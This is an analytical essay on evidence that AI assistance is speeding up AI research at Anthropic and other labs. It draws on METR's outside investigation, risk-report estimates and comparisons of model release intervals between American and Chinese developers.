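The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 still rated the model well below Anthropic's human engineers at automated AI research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic now considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

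The public version was more reassuring than the private one that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.97 figure is below Anthropic's threshold of 2, but by far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

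The August report also introduced CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of past problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Mowshowitz found 62.8 remarkably high. But Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so the test is probably too imprecise for Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview to mean much.

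Campbell (2026) reported a larger change in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. By Anthropic's published measurements, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This share does not measure how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with the rest, which raises that figure. Claude also takes time and computing power, and people check its results, which lowers the figure.

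The increase from February to August is more informative than the level, provided that Anthropic used the same definition of "leads" in both months. Todd extrapolated the trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the work people still lead will be as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. If Anthropic gave Claude the most clearly defined problems first, the increase should slow.

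Later system cards continued this trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration on the AECI at about 1.7. The two numbers measure different things, since the AECI figure includes gains from any cause.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

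METR, an outside organisation, has since checked much of this. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold details that could speed up other developers.

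METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true ratio near 1.3 or near 3. Its main measurement, on the AECI, gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was lower, at 1.4, when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

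Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit a different explanation, in which Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Recent internal models lie above that trend. An outsider who works from launches can't make this correction.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This agrees with what Anthropic said in April about the research behind Mythos Preview.

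The two estimates together give a rough figure for AI's contribution. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If progress is instead 1.3 or 3 times as fast, AI's multiplier would be about 1.2 or 2.1. The figure of 1.7 is consistent with the estimate of at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 and is a little below the central estimate in the private Risk Report.

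A multiplier of 1.7 is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic estimated in April. At an elasticity of 0.19, it would require an uplift of about 15, nearly four times what staff reported in March. Under Redwood Research's central formula, an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough. Either AI became much more helpful within seven months, or Anthropic had underestimated how much of the uplift turns into progress. Both may be true, since Anthropic's researchers were using stronger models by the autumn and giving them whole projects to lead. Uplift per person is a poor measure of progress on projects that AI carries out mostly without people.

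METR's staff, who produced the result, had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Cotra, who works at METR but reviewed the report separately, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That judgement is open to doubt because the factor of 2 comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, on which AI agents improve fastest, and because the public can't examine the evidence that AI was the main cause.

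AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR measured the pace of progress, not the time taken to develop each model or the frequency of launches. Anthropic's median release interval barely changed between 2025 and 2026. When AI began to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, the models mainly improved faster between launches.

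## Whether laboratories with stronger AI tools release faster

METR could study AI assistance closely at only one company. Comparing companies is a cruder test of premise 5, but it requires only public release dates. If AI assistance drives the pace of releases, the laboratories whose staff use the strongest models should have sped up most, and only after those models arrived. Laboratories with weaker models should have kept their old pace or sped up later.

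In June 2026 Mollick saw only Anthropic and OpenAI releasing models faster, and SwiftAlerts agreed after plotting those two alongside Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the best-known coding agents. But five laboratories form ten possible pairs, so even if tools had no effect on release intervals, the two that sped up would be the two with the best tools one time in ten. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Mollick noticed the pattern before anyone tested it.

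Google could go in either group, because SwiftAlerts describes its release pace as nearly flat through 2025 and then speeding up sharply in the second quarter of 2026. If that counts as speeding up, three of the five laboratories did. According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick had argued that self-improving AI would most likely come from those same three companies, because Meta and xAI had fallen behind and Chinese open-weight models lagged by months. There are ten ways to pick three laboratories out of five, the same as for picking two, so this match is no more convincing than a match with two.

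### Google, Meta and xAI

Google does not fit the prediction well. It had about as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and *The twilight of the chatbots*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, counts it among the three companies at the frontier. But the essay also says that "it has been a while since Google has released a new model", and Segreto found that Google's average interval between releases grew in 2026.

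LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* counts every variant a company launches, including small and specialised models. In the 180 days to early November 2026 it counted 32 releases from OpenAI, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic. By this count Google released models slightly faster than Anthropic, although it was much slower to replace its leading model.

A laboratory can develop a model quickly even when the interval between its releases is long. 新智元 reported that Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in July 2026. Google was selling models from the Gemini 4 family by mid-November, at most four and a half months later. OpenAI took longer than that to release GPT-4 after training ended.

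Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and then no major model for about a year, despite its large budget. In mid-2025 it moved its AI work into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which started a new family of models. A company rebuilding its research group will release little, whatever tools it has. SwiftAlerts still put Meta's release rate at zero in June 2026, but it had probably missed a model, since Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and the version number implies an earlier release. Meta reached Muse Spark 1.3 less than two months after 1.1, although its models were not the strongest available.

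xAI's intervals hardly changed for two years. From the first Grok in November 2023 to Grok 4.1 in November 2025, they were 145, 138, 188, 142 and 131 days. Over the same period OpenAI's and Anthropic's became much shorter, as the prediction requires. Then xAI's version numbers started to move faster. It released Grok 4.7 around 21 September 2026, 308 days after Grok 4.1. If every number in between was a release, xAI was launching a model every 51 days. It may have skipped some, and six small updates need not take more work than one Grok 4.

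### Release intervals at Chinese laboratories

新智元 counted at least 28 flagship models from ten Chinese companies by 22 September 2026, which works out at about one every 95 days for the average company, compared with 33 days for Anthropic and 44 for OpenAI. So on average, the companies without the strongest models released less often.

But some of the ten release much more often than the average. The next table applies the rule used earlier for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This rule excludes Kimi K2.7 Code and the September 2025 version of Kimi K2.

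| Alibaba | Days | Moonshot | Days | Z.ai | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 16 Feb 2026 | – | Kimi K2, 11 Jul 2025 | – | GLM-4.5, 28 Jul 2025 | – |
| Qwen3.6-Max, 20 Apr 2026 | 63 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 Nov 2025 | 118 | GLM-4.6, 30 Sep 2025 | 64 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | } 105 | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 82 | GLM-4.7, 22 Dec 2025 | 83 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 3 Aug 2026 | for both | Kimi K2.6, 20 Apr 2026 | 83 | GLM-5, 12 Feb 2026 | 52 |
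| Qwen4-Max, 11 Nov 2026 | 100 | Kimi K3, 16 Jul 2026 | 87 | GLM-5.1, 7 Apr 2026 | 54 |
| | | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 Oct 2026 | 99 | GLM-5.2, 16 Jun 2026 | 70 |
| | | | | GLM-5.3, 18 Aug 2026 | 63 |

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, gives its models' release dates in *New Released*. Most of the Moonshot dates come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi Open Platform*, SemiAnalysis and systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*. The K3 date comes from Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), and the K3.1 Pro date comes from the Bloomberg coverage that Сизов (2026) links to in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*.

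Alibaba's Qwen team dates Qwen3.5 in its log of open models. CnTechPost covered the preview of the next model, Qwen3.6-Max, in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026). Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3.7-Max in *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*, and Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

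A company can release as often as OpenAI without having the strongest models. Z.ai launched a new flagship every 64 days on average between July 2025 and August 2026. From August 2025, OpenAI averaged 67 days and Anthropic 58. Alibaba averaged 67 days after Qwen3.5. Moonshot AI acknowledges in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 by then.

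The prediction is about speeding up, though, and none of these three companies clearly sped up. Z.ai's first three intervals averaged 66 days and its last three averaged 62. On 27 November, 101 days after GLM-5.3, *New Released* listed no newer Z.ai flagship, and that wait is longer than any of Z.ai's earlier intervals. Moonshot's last four intervals rose slightly, from 82 to 99 days. Alibaba's last interval was its longest in the table, although LMMarketCap lists a variant from late September, Qwen3.8 Max Prime, that would split it in two. The gap between Alibaba's whole-number generations grew from about 11 months between Qwen2 and Qwen3 to about 18 months between Qwen3 and Qwen4.

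Many of these launches were updates to existing models. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to pretrain K2's base, and K2.6 kept the same architecture. K3 came 370 days after K2. Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5.

The rule is harder to apply to DeepSeek's releases because the company often updates a model under its old name. A broader count, based on DeepSeek's *Change Log*, includes every new version of any language model. On that count, the average interval was 37 days from May to December 2024, 49 days from December 2024 to December 2025, and 53 days from December 2025 to October 2026. DeepSeek therefore slowed down a little, even leaving aside the 484 days it spent on a single base model.

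DeepSeek's releases were bunched together in 2026, which its averages do not show. The company released nothing for 144 days before V4 in April and nothing for 98 days after it, then released five versions in 78 days, starting on 31 July. The first was the finished V4-Flash, which had the same architecture and size as the April preview; DeepSeek had only post-trained it again. Much of the apparent acceleration that autumn came from DeepSeek finishing models it had already previewed.

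### Chinese models that helped build their successors

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax has reported that a model helped develop itself. MiniMax released the model, M2.7, on 18 March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). MiniMax called it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* compared MiniMax's claim to OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex.

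An internal version of M2.7 first built a research harness for running experiments. A researcher on MiniMax's reinforcement learning team discusses an idea with the model, which then reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. While the experiment runs, M2.7 reads the logs, looks for faults and fixes the code, and people make the important decisions. MiniMax estimates that the model handles 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow. By Amdahl's law, the team could then work at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast, even if M2.7 did its part instantly. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, describes this approach as humans steering while models build.

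MiniMax also had M2.7 work alone for more than 100 rounds on a programming system, which raised the system's score on internal tests by 30 per cent. M2.7 tuned settings such as how randomly a model picks its next word, wrote clearer instructions and added a check for endless loops. These changes improved the software around a model but did not change the model itself.

MiniMax's estimate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. Taken literally, the figures would mean that MiniMax, a far smaller company with a weaker model, was getting much more help from AI in March than Anthropic was. The difference probably arises because handling part of a workflow is a much looser standard than leading the work. Such reports therefore can't be used to rank laboratories by how much AI helps them, and testing the prediction requires that ranking.

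MiniMax is the only Chinese developer here whose intervals shortened. It released M2 in October 2025, M2.1 in December, M2.5 in February and M2.7 in March, at intervals of about eight, seven and five weeks. The five-week interval fits the prediction because it preceded M2.7, which MiniMax says helped build itself, but it is only one interval.

Moonshot's record is evidence against a link between stronger AI tools and faster releases. The company reported that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. K3's successor then took 99 days, longer than any wait since K2 Thinking. DeepSeek described V4 at launch as its in-house coding agent, and then released no new version for more than three months.

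These companies may also use their American rivals' tools. Claude Code can run models from other companies. Z.ai advertised GLM-4.5 as compatible with it, DeepSeek did the same for V4, and Moonshot ran some of its tests of K3 in it. This shows that their staff work with Claude Code, but not that they use Claude models for research. American companies have also used Moonshot's Kimi models, according to Fortune. It reported that the coding company Cursor used one to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

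Such borrowing weakens the comparison, just as a drug trial is weakened when patients in the control group take the drug. The two groups then look alike even if the drug works. Frequent releases from Chinese laboratories are therefore good evidence that a company can release often without having the strongest models, but much weaker evidence that AI assistance makes no difference.

Catching up is also easier than leading. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and measured how long open models took to catch up with the first leading closed model of each. That time halved with each era. Once a leading laboratory has shown that an approach works, others can figure out how to copy it without repeating the failed experiments. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.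 A company that catches up this way can release good models quickly with little help from coding agents, although distillation is itself help from a stronger AI.

### When the intervals began to shorten

According to Anthropic's account of its own work, staff wrote code themselves until 2023, and early chatbots helped with short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025. Agents that could run code and carry out longer tasks arrived in 2025. If AI assistance shortened the release intervals, most of the shortening should have come after those agents arrived.

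About half of the fall in OpenAI's median release interval since 2023 had happened by 2024, or nearly nine tenths under the looser rule that counts every new version of the leading model. The exact shares mean little because there were so few intervals in 2023, but OpenAI was clearly speeding up before coding agents could have helped much. The acceleration in capability that Epoch AI measured also began in 2024.

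Anthropic's record at first seems to fit the prediction better. If the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as a release, the company launched a leading model every 104 to 133 days from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no sign of a speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, the same day as Claude Code. Since then the average interval has been 62 days, down from 119.

The change came too quickly for Claude Code to explain most of it. Claude Opus 4, the first model of the faster period, launched only 87 days after Claude Code, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work on it already. Staff reported an uplift of only about 1.5 that year. If Claude Code were the main cause, the intervals should also have shrunk more as Claude came to write most of the company's code, but the average fell only from 68 days for the first four intervals of the faster period to 58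 for the next six.

新智元 gives a different picture for 2026. By its count, Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. The article attributes the faster releases to Claude's growing share of research, which reached 12 per cent in May and 22 per cent in July. It adds that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as the company's human researchers. But the count of Anthropic's releases includes models that were not its strongest, such as Opus 5, and the average interval between major releases lengthened from 49 days in the first half to 77 in the second. More AI assistance may have let Anthropic keep more product lines up to date, which would be a real gain, but a larger budget could have had the same effect.

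### Other differences between the laboratories

Chips are the most obvious difference between the American and Chinese companies. Moonshot ran some of K3's benchmark tests on H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules. Since coding help speeds up progress less when chips are scarce, Z.ai or Moonshot could have tools as good as Anthropic's and still gain less from them.

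SwiftAlerts cited better use of chips as a sign of the self-improvement loop. Its example was FlashAttention-4, a method for speeding up a central calculation in language models, which reached 71 per cent utilisation on Nvidia's B200 chips in March 2026. The method's developers published it, so any laboratory with suitable chips can use it. Advances like this could speed up the whole industry but can't explain why some laboratories sped up more than others.

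Management changes have had very different effects on release pace. Meta's reorganisation coincided with a year without a major model. Alibaba's Qwen team lost senior leaders and other researchers, as VentureBeat's *New MiniMax M2.7 proprietary AI model is self-evolving* reported in March 2026, but Alibaba launched four more flagships by mid-November. With so few laboratories to compare, one such event can decide whether those with stronger AI tools appear to release faster.

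Researchers also move towards companies that are already doing well. SwiftAlerts reported that in one week of June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, joined OpenAI to lead its architecture research. These moves came too late to explain the earlier speed-up, but they show how good releases and good tools can share a cause. Strong researchers and plenty of money produce strong models, which are both the releases that outsiders count and the tools that staff use. Good releases and good tools would therefore occur together even if the tools saved no time.

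To separate the effect of AI tools from the effects of staff, chips and budget, an analyst would need a laboratory whose tools improved suddenly while the other three stayed much the same. Anthropic came close in late February 2026, when its staff got Claude Mythos Preview. Its four major-release intervals up to Opus 4.7, which was released too soon afterwards for the new model to have helped much, averaged 64 days. The next four averaged 52 days, but the drop comes entirely from the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If Fable 5 is not counted as a separate release, the later average is 69 days, slightly longer than before.
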